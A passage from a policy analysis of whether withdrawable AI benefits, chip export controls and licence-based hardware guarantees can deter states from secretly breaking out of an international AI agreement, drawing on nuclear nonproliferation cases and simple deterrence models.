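Sanctions can still work after a programme has started if the government underestimated how likely or how severe they would be. South Korea and Taiwan began before Congress passed the laws, so they had less reason to expect punishment. Iraq and, for a time, Iran made concessions when many countries joined in and the sanctions did more damage than they had foreseen. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) uses Taiwan and Pakistan to argue that a credible threat can stop an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and underestimated the chance of punishment. In Pakistan, these conditions never held together for long enough. The threat was serious in 1979, but American aid was small then, and by the time aid was large, the threat was no longer serious.

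The broad trend supports Miller's argument. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The countries that started later, such as Iran and Iraq, depended little on the United States.

But other things changed in the same years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was still new, and the main nuclear exporters began coordinating their controls in the mid-1970s. Miller's results hold when he accounts for whether each country had joined the treaty. As Fuhrmann notes, though, the treaty may also have affected countries that had not joined, and its early years overlap too closely with those of the American laws for statistics to separate their effects. American officials also pressed suppliers, and wholly or partly prevented the sale of enrichment or reprocessing technology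 to South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Brazil and Iran, or got stricter controls on it. Some governments may therefore have stopped because they could not get the equipment, rather than because they feared losing benefits.

Sarkar, a historian who also took part in the roundtable, doubts that American policy was consistent enough to deter. She cites the fuel waivers for India, Washington's tolerance of Pakistan's programme, and its public silence after a suspected nuclear test in the Indian Ocean in 1979. A government that noticed these exceptions would have taken the threat less seriously. If it expected a president to waive the penalty two times out of three, a threatened loss of 3 would count as only 1. Miller's evidence suggests that even this smaller expected loss was enough to deter many dependent states, but it doesn't establish how much more a consistent policy would have achieved.

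Miller adds in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that for a threat of sanctions to work, governments must believe they can avoid sanctions by showing restraint. South Africa's leaders thought that stopping their nuclear programme would not end the sanctions against them, because those sanctions were also a response to apartheid.

### Why power reactors rarely led to bombs

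Civilian nuclear power is hard to use in a conditional bargain because the recipient gains skills that a weapons programme needs. Miller (2017) argues that a country with civilian nuclear power also has more to lose from a cut-off and is more likely to be caught seeking weapons, and that these effects roughly offset the technical help.

He compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000. Those with a working power reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.17 percent a year, against 0.25 percent for those without. When he also counted reactors under construction, the rate was higher for countries with reactors, at 0.51 percent against 0.20 percent. But that difference shrank and lost statistical significance once he accounted for income and industrial capacity. A strong industrial base multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by about seven. A nuclear energy programme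 raised the odds by an estimated 40 percent, but this was not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

Of the 17 countries that sought nuclear weapons after 1954, four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without. These numbers are so small that moving one doubtful case, North Korea, into the group with energy programmes changes the success rates from 44 and 38 percent to 50 and 29 percent.

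American intelligence agencies underestimated weapons programmes in about 15 percent of declassified assessments of countries with reactors working or under construction, compared with 52 percent for countries without them. But they overestimated programmes in 48 percent of assessments of countries with reactors, compared with 15 percent for the rest. Reactors drew the agencies' attention, which mostly replaced underestimates with overestimates. Having fewer underestimates helps deterrence, but under an AI agreement, more overestimates would increase the risk that a provider cuts off a recipient that has complied.

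Sweden shows how a country can come to have more to lose from a cut-off. In the late 1940s, its planners intended to generate electricity and produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product. By 1963, officials had concluded that reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper, and these came with American inspections. The United States kept the price of the fuel low to encourage such choices. Sweden came to depend on American fuel because it was the better option, and a weapons programme would then have put its electricity plans at risk. Miller considers this one significant reason among several for Sweden's decision not to build a bomb.

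Smaller benefits seem to work less well. Other researchers have found that nuclear cooperation agreements and technical aid from the IAEA are associated with a higher likelihood of seeking weapons. Miller suggests that losing such help harms a country far less than losing the fuel for its power stations. A benefit that builds skills must therefore be large and hard to replace for its withdrawal to offset the help it gives.

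A country that held back from building a bomb could still be close to having one. In data that Miller cites, 21 countries have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear energy programmes. They kept a *latent capability*, meaning the skills, equipment and materials to build a weapon quickly. American leverage over such countries has also weakened. In 2017 roughly 60 reactors were under construction worldwide, and only four of them were export sales by American companies.

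### Aid or protection?

The United States also protected most of the countries that gave in to its pressure. Bell (2023) lists alliances, troop deployments, sanctions and civilian nuclear cooperation among the tools Washington has used to prevent proliferation, often on the same countries. Perhaps allies went without nuclear weapons because they felt safe, and the threats to their aid made little difference.

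Miller's data cannot isolate the effect of cutting off aid, because his measure of dependence combines trade, aid and American troops. The cases of South Korea and Taiwan do not isolate it either. Miller says that threats to stop defending them and to cut off foreign aid played a key role in both cases, alongside the threat to nuclear supplies. South Korea's programme began as American troops were leaving, and Taiwan's interest in nuclear weapons revived after its defence treaty with the United States lapsed in 1980, which suggests that both governments wanted the weapons because they feared for their security.

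But an ally's protection was not always enough to stop a weapons programme. France belonged to NATO and had American troops on its soil when it tested a bomb in 1960, and the United States had neither threatened nor imposed sanctions to stop it. South Korea and Taiwan both had defence treaties when they started their programmes. Taiwan gave up its programme in 1988, after its treaty had ended but while the United States could still withhold arms and reactor fuel. Sweden belonged to no alliance, but its dependence on American fuel was still a reason not to build a bomb. Most plausibly, protection reduced the desire for weapons, while the threat of a cut-off stopped some governments that still wanted them.

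Threats to cut off aid alone have the weakest record of stopping weapons programmes. None of the four cases shows a government giving up a programme just to keep its aid, and Pakistan, which mainly stood to lose aid, kept building. An American-led AI coalition could also threaten to stop defending its allies, as the United States did with South Korea. But an ally that begins to doubt its protector has a new reason to want the forbidden technology, so the threat would increase the motive for breakout as well as the penalty.

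## When breakout promises a decisive advantage

A nuclear bomb made Pakistan harder to attack but did not let it dominate other countries. Some researchers think the most advanced AI could give its owner a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A government that expected to gain such a lead might consider the loss of the agreement's benefits minor by comparison.

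### When the project survives the cut-off

The basic formula assumed that discovery ends both the benefits and the secret project. Suppose instead that discovery ends only the benefits. Maravia's engineers keep working, and the forbidden model arrives after T years whether or not inspectors find the project. The last term, x^T W, becomes d^T W, because only the wait now reduces what the model is worth today. The threat deters Maravia if

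b(1 − x^T)/(1 − x) + d^T W < b/(1 − d)

With the same numbers as before (b = 1, d = 0.9, T = 4), the largest W at which the threat still deters breakout falls from 27.5 to 11.3 at p = 0.2, and from 201 to 12.6 at p = 0.5. Even if inspectors are certain to find the project in its first year, it is only 13.7.

Better detection adds so little because Maravia gets the model after four years even if its work is discovered. From then on it has the model instead of the benefits, which would have been worth 10 at that point. Discovery only adds the loss of benefits while the work is still going on. At most, Maravia loses the benefits of years two, three and four, which raises the threshold by 3.7.

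Larger benefits still help in proportion to their size, but the provider soon reaches the limit of what it can supply. Suppose Maravia valued dominance at 4,500, or 45 years of its income before the deal. At p = 0.2, the provider would have to supply benefits worth about 400 a year to a country whose total income as a member is 130 a year.

A cut-off can also deter by slowing the project down. If discovery in the first year is certain and losing the provider's chips stretches the work from four years to eight, the cut-off deters Maravia for any W up to 20.9. Maravia would go seven years without benefits instead of three, and it places less value on a model that is eight years away. Delay has less effect on a patient government. At d = 0.97, the same four extra years raise the threshold by 13 percent, compared with 52 percent at d = 0.9.

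Delay also makes inspections more useful, because earlier discovery leaves more work to slow down. The last column of the table assumes that discovery after one year stretches the remaining three years of work to seven, and that later discovery slows the remaining work in the same proportion.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Largest W deterred if discovery stops the project | If discovery only ends the benefits | If discovery ends the benefits and slows the project |
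|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27.5 | 11.3 | 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 12.6 | 16.8 |
| 1 | no limit | 13.7 | 20.9 |

At p = 0.2 the delay adds only 1.6, because inspectors have slightly less than a 50% chance of finding the project before its final year.

### How much delay is realistic

China offers the best evidence on delay, because it is the closest rival to the United States and makes some of its own chips.

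Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia in 2026, with a quarter as many chips, each about a seventh as fast. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030, partly because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then inferred which chips it probably uses. They put its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee,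 has about 14 times as much.

Dan Wang's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, puts the lead of American models over Chinese ones at six to nine months, although the United States has roughly seven times as much compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes China's closeness to three American inputs: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese laboratories used to train their own. Smuggling alone may account for much of it, since a median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has smugglers bringing in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. In November 2026 the US government and the American laboratories moved against all three at once. Parekh shows the American lead growing as a result, from between three and six months to nine.

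A country can also make up for scarce chips by pooling them in one project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that companies split each country's chips among many projects, so even Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In the paper's forecast, China gathers 10 percent of the world's compute into one national effort. A recipient that lost half its chips but pooled the rest might give its secret project more compute than any of its companies had before.

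In the formula, a nine-month delay raises the threshold when discovery is certain from 13.7 to 14.8, while a four-year delay raises it to 20.9. The nine-month figure is probably too low for a breakout. Chinese laboratories are following a path American ones have already taken, partly by training on American models. If an agreement had stopped the Americans at the limit, a state that went past it would have nobody to copy. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) adds that extra compute speeds up progress more as AI improves, because more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments. Losing chips would then delay a project more than it does now.

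But a cut-off can't take back chips that have already arrived. If Horinger's chips ran at about 40 percent of their rated speed, they could perform 10^25 operations in roughly four days. That was the highest threshold in the draft treaties that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed. Losing new deliveries would hardly affect a state that only wanted to cross that threshold, but it would matter to a state that had to outrun the United States, because that would take far more compute over a longer time.

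The provider can also undermine its own threat by offering chips as the benefit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would supply more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 under a complete export ban with no smuggling, but less than four times as much if it approved sales of the B30A, a more advanced Nvidia chip. Such sales would give China more to lose from a later cut-off but also leave it with a stockpile large enough to shorten the delay.

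### Would a winner still need the benefits?

A cut-off hurts the recipient only while it needs what the provider supplies. If Maravia built a better model than the provider's, it could run its hospitals on its own system, sell access to its neighbours and perhaps dictate terms to the provider. It would have gone without benefits for a few years in exchange for a possibly permanent advantage. The provider cannot always deter breakout by offering more, because in Coe and Vaynman's model it will not offer benefits worth more than it saves by avoiding a race.

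This argument assumes that completing the project brings victory, but several things could go wrong. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list what the US government would have to do to establish control over AI worldwide. It would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome hardware or software limits, keep control of its own systems, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power at home. If each of these seven steps had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the whole plan would have a 21 percent chance. A prize worth 50 would then have an expected value of 10.5, just below the 11.3 that the threat deters at p = 0.2.

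Once rivals discovered the project, they would probably drop their own restraint, leaving the cheating state with only a head start over them. This is a serious deterrent for a state that trails, because the agreement holds back the countries most likely to beat it.

The winner may also be unable to control what it builds. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default result of building superintelligence soon. A government that agreed would see little value in winning. But the danger deters only governments that believe in it, and those most willing to start a secret project are probably the ones that trust their engineers to control the result.

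None of this helps much if the gain from breakout is large enough. A 21 percent chance of something worth 1,000 has an expected value of 210, about ten times the highest threshold in the table for a project that survives discovery. Uncertainty therefore protects the agreement better against a government with moderate ambitions than against one set on dominance.

### Great powers and middle powers

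Few recipients have anything close to a 21 percent chance. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. A middle power with a 1 percent chance at a prize of 1,000 would value that chance at 10, so the loss of benefits can deter it from breakout even if the project continues.

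A country like Maravia would also suffer a longer delay, because it has no chipmaker of its own comparable to Huawei. If losing foreign chips stretched its project from four years to twenty, and discovery in the first year were certain, the threat of withdrawal would deter it for any W up to 74. The threat can therefore still work against such a country, because its W consists mainly of security, prestige and income, as in the basic calculation, and the provider can hope to outweigh those.

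Middle powers can still affect the outcome of a race between other countries. A great power could place a secret project in a country with weak inspections, or researchers barred from frontier work at home could move there. The prospect of losing benefits such as its hospitals' AI may deter that country from hosting either, since it would bear the loss to help another country dominate.

China, by contrast, has its own chips and models, so it would gain less from a subscription or a block of American compute. It also has a real chance of matching the United States, whose lead the Carnegie Endowment calls fragile because grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition are growing constraints at home. Between two such powers, the threat of losing benefits can deter breakout a little, but most of the deterrence has to come from what each would do after discovering the other's breakout.

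### A resumed race as the penalty

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask whether two such powers would keep an AI agreement. They assume the AI chips carry a secure processor that can prove to outsiders what the chips are doing. Neither side gives the other benefits it could withdraw. If one side cheats and the other finds out, the agreement ends and both race.

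Call the value of continued cooperation 1 and the value of winning the race V. A race ends in catastrophe for both sides with probability r. If it does not, the side that cheated first wins with probability q. Losing the race counts as 0, the same as a catastrophe. Neither side gains by cheating if

V(1 − r)q < 1

Aarne and Petrie take V to be at most 1.5 and r to be at least 0.1. Cheating then makes sense only for a country that expects at least a 74 percent chance of winning. They think fast detection would keep its chances well below that, since the other side could respond before the cheating country had built up a lead. Their figure for r draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was at least 5 percent. They argue that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race.

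The choice of V is harder to defend. Aarne and Petrie say that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put V between 2 and 10. They settle on 1.5 as a compromise between such a state and one that cares little for gains beyond what it has. With r = 0.1, cheating becomes worthwhile at a 56 percent chance of winning if V = 2, and at 11 percent if V = 10. Raising the risk of catastrophe to r = 0.33 brings the threshold for V = 2 back to about 75 percent. The agreement is therefore stable if both governments are either fairly content with their present position or very afraid of the race. That condition fails if either government wants to dominate and thinks it can do so safely.

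Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe makes cheating look less attractive than it is, because most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would drop from 74 to 68 percent. The assumption also makes the penalty more credible. A country that expects nothing from defeat has nothing to lose by racing, but one that finds defeat tolerable might accept it rather than enter a race that would probably kill everyone. Gan found this reluctance to race in the version of his model with an 80 percent risk of catastrophe.

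Conditional benefits would modestly increase the penalty for cheating. If cooperation brought each side an extra benefit of 0.1 that ended with the agreement, the chance of winning needed to justify cheating would rise from 74 to 81 percent. Aarne and Petrie suggest offering benefits for a different purpose, to persuade a leader who might refuse to sign because it has a good chance of winning. The laggard could make concessions to the leader, so the benefits would flow from the weaker side to the stronger.

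Aarne and Petrie also consider adding denial, by building chips that block forbidden training runs. A state could then leave the agreement only by defeating the safeguards or making new chips without them, and the second route would give everyone else time to respond. But one state might secretly find a flaw that let it remove the restrictions from its own chips while its rivals' chips stayed restricted. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. They make an exception for cases where breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage. A resumed race would come too late to deter that, so only chips that blocked the run could prevent it. They don't consider such a sudden victory plausible at present.

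### A coalition that controls the chips

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) claims that an agreement to halt superintelligence can hold even if some countries never join. The coalition it proposes would include the United States and China, along with Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries essential to the chip supply chain. Outsiders could not soon replace the Dutch chipmaking machines or the Taiwanese factories, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

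Members could use the coalition's compute for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help. Outsiders would lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services. Members could not fund, teach or equip forbidden research anywhere. If a country still moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks on the project and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

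In the formula, sanctions add to b, and chip controls and minor sabotage lengthen T. Seizing the hardware restores the original assumption that discovery stops the project. Even if the coalition stopped only half the projects it discovered, the threshold would rise from 11.3 to 16 at p = 0.2, and from 13.7 to 27.4 if discovery were certain.

MIRI's team wants more than lost benefits to deter breakout because it believes that one uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so an agreement that deterred nine states out of ten would still fail. It applies the same reasoning to members that leave. A departing state would have twelve months to help dismantle its large chip clusters, and the coalition could still use force against it afterwards if it raced to build superintelligence.

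The claim is strongest for middle powers, which rely on the coalition for chips and could do little to stop a raid on a data centre. Even for them, it depends on the coalition finding the project in time, and the team concedes that better algorithms outside the coalition could eventually cancel its advantage in compute. The team's own historical example also gives mixed support, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions from most of the world.

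The plan can work against China or the United States only if both have joined. Without China, the coalition would face a rival with its own chip industry and nuclear weapons. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where countries restrain one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and they doubt that it would be stable. The threat works only if each country can see its rivals' projects and reach them, and a government planning a breakout would try to prevent both. The MIRI team expects that some other countries might give up on the agreement and start racing too if they came to doubt that they could stop a project in time.

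## Which AI benefits can be withdrawn

Unless it seizes hardware, a provider can withdraw only what it continues to supply. If the coalition cut Maravia off, Maravia's doctors would lose the hosted model within an hour, but the chips in its data centres would keep working for years. The table compares the main benefits, assuming no other supplier steps in.

| Benefit | Left after an hour | Left after a year | Left after five years | Reason |
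|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model access | Saved outputs | Saved outputs | Saved outputs, now dated | The model runs on the provider's machines |
| Rented cloud compute | Results already copied home, including any trained model | The same | The same, now dated | The cloud company keeps the chips |
| Exported chips | All | Most | Perhaps half, far behind new ones | Maravia holds the hardware and loses only updates, repairs and replacements |
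| Exported chips with a renewable licence (design only) | All, until the licence runs out | None, if the controls hold | None, if the controls hold | The chips stop without fresh permission |
| Downloaded weights | A full copy | A full copy | A full copy of an old model | Nobody can recall a file |
| Trained staff | All their skills | Nearly all | Most, though some people emigrate or fall behind | The knowledge is in people's heads |
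| Money paid as a lump sum | All of it | Savings and whatever it bought | The same | The provider has nothing left to stop |
| Money paid as a stream | Instalments already paid | Savings and whatever they bought | The same | Only future instalments stop |

Exported chips lose their value faster for some uses than for others. If one in ten failed each year and Maravia could replace none, 59 percent would still work after five years. If the world's computing power doubled every year over the same period, a stock that began as 1 percent of the total would fall to less than 0.02 percent. As with the chips already at Horinger, the remaining chips would be enough for a training run of a fixed size but not to compete in a race.

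### Closing accounts

Every request that a Maravian hospital sends to the hosted model carries a digital key tied to the hospital's account. If the provider cancels the key, its servers reject the next request. The United States used this kind of power in June 2026, when it suspended access to two AI models.

Finding all of a recipient's users is harder. Providers can check payment details, company registrations and network addresses, but a determined user can go through a foreign subsidiary, a reseller or a relay that hides where the request came from. These workarounds would hardly help a hospital system, which needs large, lawful and dependable access, but they would be more useful to a secret project if it needs only enough of the model's outputs to train its own model.

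Rented compute poses the same problem, because the chip's owner may not know who is behind a customer. According to Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule issued in November 2026 requires overseas data centres to get an American licence before renting Chinese firms advanced chips with more than 12 million points of processing performance. That is about 760 H100s on the measure American chip rules normally use. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, so their customers got three months' warning. Nvidia has also begun asking "neoclouds", the companies that buy its chips and rent them out, for customer lists before it allocates chips to them.

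### Updates, parts and repairs

Once chips are in Maravia, the provider can stop software updates, refuse repairs and decline to sell replacements. These measures work slowly because a data centre with last year's software can still run last year's models, though it gradually becomes less secure and less able to run new ones.

The machines that make chips depend much more on their manufacturers, whose engineers have to service them. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would use this dependence against China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that negotiators softened the bill's servicing rules, so that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the work. A permission requirement suits a conditional bargain better than a ban does,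 because officials can grant permission while the recipient complies and refuse it if the recipient stops complying. Refusing would also cost the provider's side money, since ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

Engineers have proposed a way to make exported chips almost as easy to withdraw as a subscription. Aarne and Petrie call the underlying technology *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*. In their design, each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a security processor that verifies it. The processor could also enforce rules, such as requiring a current licence for the chip to run.

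In a licensing system of this kind, the manufacturer could equip each chip's security processor with a secret key that identifies the chip and a public key for checking that licences are genuine. A licensing authority would then issue a licence, which is a short, digitally signed message allowing that one chip to run until a certain date or for a certain number of operations. The security processor would check the signature and unlock the chip. If the licence limits operations instead of time, the owner cannot extend it by setting back a clock.

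As the licence nears expiry, the chip produces a renewal request containing a fresh random number. The authority checks that the owner is still complying and returns a new licence containing the same number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old one. The messages are small enough to send over the internet or carry into a sealed site on a memory stick.

The authority refuses renewal by doing nothing. The old licence expires, and the chip stops or runs very slowly. Maravia could not prevent this by disconnecting its data centre, because the chip does not need to receive a stop signal. The Pressler amendment's yearly certificate worked on the same principle.

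The length of the licence determines how soon a refusal to renew it takes effect. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its rated speed needs about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations, the highest threshold in the draft treaties. If Maravia renewed a 90-day licence just before the breach, it could complete three such runs before the licence expired, whereas a weekly licence would let it complete only about a quarter of one. But with weekly licences, a week-long outage at the licensing authority would also stop the chips of every honest user.

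An owner who wanted to keep the chips running would have to obtain forged licences, tamper with the security processor, or find chips that never had one. Aarne and Petrie's defences include enclosures that disable the chip when someone opens them, guarded factories, and detailed tests on one finished device in a thousand. Those tests would have about a 10 percent chance of catching at least one compromised chip if 100 had been altered during production, 63 percent if 1,000 had been, and more than 99.9 percent if 10,000 had been. They would therefore be good at exposing an attempt to equip a large secret data centre, but would often miss a handful of altered chips. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. Licensing also does not cover the millions of ordinary chips already in use, which a treaty would have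 to register and monitor separately.

Recipients would have their own worries about the security processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want them to be hard to open. They advise against having each bloc build the other's processors, because the builder could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips. A safer design would put two processors in every device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly permit forbidden work, but either could still shut chips down by planting a fault in its processor to cause a mismatch. Maravia, which makes no chips, would also have to trust the two blocs not to collude.

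### What is on sale in 2026

Aarne and Petrie describe the full system as a proposal. Some parts exist, including commercial security modules and open-source designs for them, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial versions could withstand a hostile state. Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, sells nothing that needs a renewed licence to operate. Nvidia says its chips have no hardware tracking and no kill switch (a control that would let someone else disable them remotely).

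Nvidia offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The operator of a data centre installs a program that reports each chip's temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's introduction for developers, the service also uses cryptography to check the integrity of the chips. The program can only read data and cannot change how a chip runs, so Nvidia cannot use it to withdraw anything. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

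Fleet Intelligence can also estimate where a chip is by measuring how long messages take to travel between the customer's system and Nvidia's servers (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*). Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a reply comes back within one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away by cable. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing the Georgetown research centre CSET, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from a Malaysian data centre just across the strait.

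A location check can expose smuggling, which raises the chance of detecting a breakout that relies on smuggled chips. But it cannot show what a chip is used for, so a chip in its approved building can pass the check while training a forbidden model.

### The dispute over location checks and remote disabling

In August 2025, Nvidia opposed suggestions that exported chips should have kill switches (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hackers could exploit any switch that officials could use. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. The security argument is strongest against secret switches, but a licence that the buyer knows about would also carry risks. Someone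 who stole the licensing authority's signing key could license any chip, and someone who disabled the authority could eventually stop all the chips.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar objection to location checks, warning that they could weaken the systems that depend on the chips. The objection is less persuasive here because a program that only reports data gives an attacker far less than an off switch would, though any added software is one more thing to attack.

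Chipmakers have also questioned whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately assured him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) also supports Foster's position, reporting that developers had already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s by May 2026.

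Nvidia then publicly changed course. On 30 November, the day before its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about chips reaching China, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department will use the records in audits. Nvidia gave no start date.

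Companies that serve foreign buyers worry mainly about delay and suspicion. The November rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the rules risk "vilifying an entire region" and burden customers who have already passed background checks. He also said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped win approval. Some buyers, then, will accept monitoring in return for chips, a small version of the bargain Maravia would be making. China, the main target of the controls, objects to them altogether, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported its protest in July.

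Congress is close to making location checks law. By October, the full House had passed its version of the yearly defence bill, and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding three chip bills to the package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal, his was the last approval the sponsors needed. The three bills are the MATCH Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. None of them was law as of 5 December, but two House committees want Congress to finish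 by the end of the year (EconoTimes, *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End*, 2026).

The Chip Security Act would require checks on whether exported chips have been diverted, but it would not let anyone switch them off. The version in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in the House in June, gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. On-site audits, sworn statements by a trusted company and timed signals would all qualify. Chips inside the United States are exempt. The department may also recommend looser export limits for chips with such checks, so accepting monitoring could lead to more access.

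Huizenga's text of the bill provides only that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, and it leaves the department's other powers untouched. It also requires later studies of ways to prevent unauthorised use, after which the department could demand stronger mechanisms. Supporters therefore go too far when they describe the bill as a ban on kill switches, as Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* does when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The wording would give limited comfort to a foreign buyer who fears remote disabling.

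### Easy to stop, hard to rely on

A provider gets the most leverage from the benefits it can stop fastest, but a careful recipient will value those benefits least. Suppose Maravia thinks there is a one in ten chance each year that the provider will permanently end a benefit for reasons unrelated to compliance, such as an election or a trade dispute. If s is that chance and d is the annual discount factor, a benefit of b a year is worth b/(1 − d(1 − s)) today. With b = 1 and d = 0.9, that is 5.3, compared with 10 if Maravia were certain the benefit would last. A lump sum invested to yield the same income would be worth 10, but the provider could not threaten to take it back. To make the revocable benefit equally attractive, the provider would have to offer about 1.9 a year.

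Distrust also weakens the threat of withdrawal. If Maravia expects to lose the benefit even if it complies, cheating puts only 5.3 at risk instead of 10. Being able to stop a benefit quickly therefore helps the provider only if the recipient believes the provider will stop it for a breach and for little else.

Recipients make the problem worse by preparing for withdrawal. A hospital that doubts the hosted model will last keeps its old software and the staff who know how to use it, so it gains less from the model and loses less when access ends. Chips licensed for several months at a time would be easier to plan around, because the hospital would have time to arrange something else if renewal were refused, but a secret training project would have those months too.

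### Hospitals and power grids

Maravia's patients would be among the first to suffer from a cut-off, though they would have had no part in a secret training run. If hospitals use the hosted model to read scans and the grid operator uses it to balance supply, ending the service could delay diagnoses and cause blackouts. Nvidia says its processors are also used in CT and MRI scanners and air-traffic radar. Huizenga's text requires checks only on chips designed or marketed for AI data centres, so it would not cover a processor built into a scanner. The greater danger is to services that hospitals run in data centres or rent from abroad.

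A provider that hosts the model can limit the harm from withdrawal by closing a defence ministry's account and leaving hospitals' accounts open. It has less control over exported chips, since the same chips could analyse medical scans and train a forbidden model. Chips licensed to run approved models but not to train new ones could separate the two uses, but none are on sale.

Exempting services that civilians depend on reduces the provider's leverage. If hospitals and the grid account for 30 of the 45 a year that Maravia stands to lose, exempting them leaves only 15. Threatening to cut them off may gain the provider little, because the officials running a secret project might feel hardly any of the harm and might doubt that a democratic government would knowingly shut down hospital services. A provider that would not cut off hospitals and the grid should calculate its leverage from the 15.

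## IAEA technical cooperation as a conditional benefit

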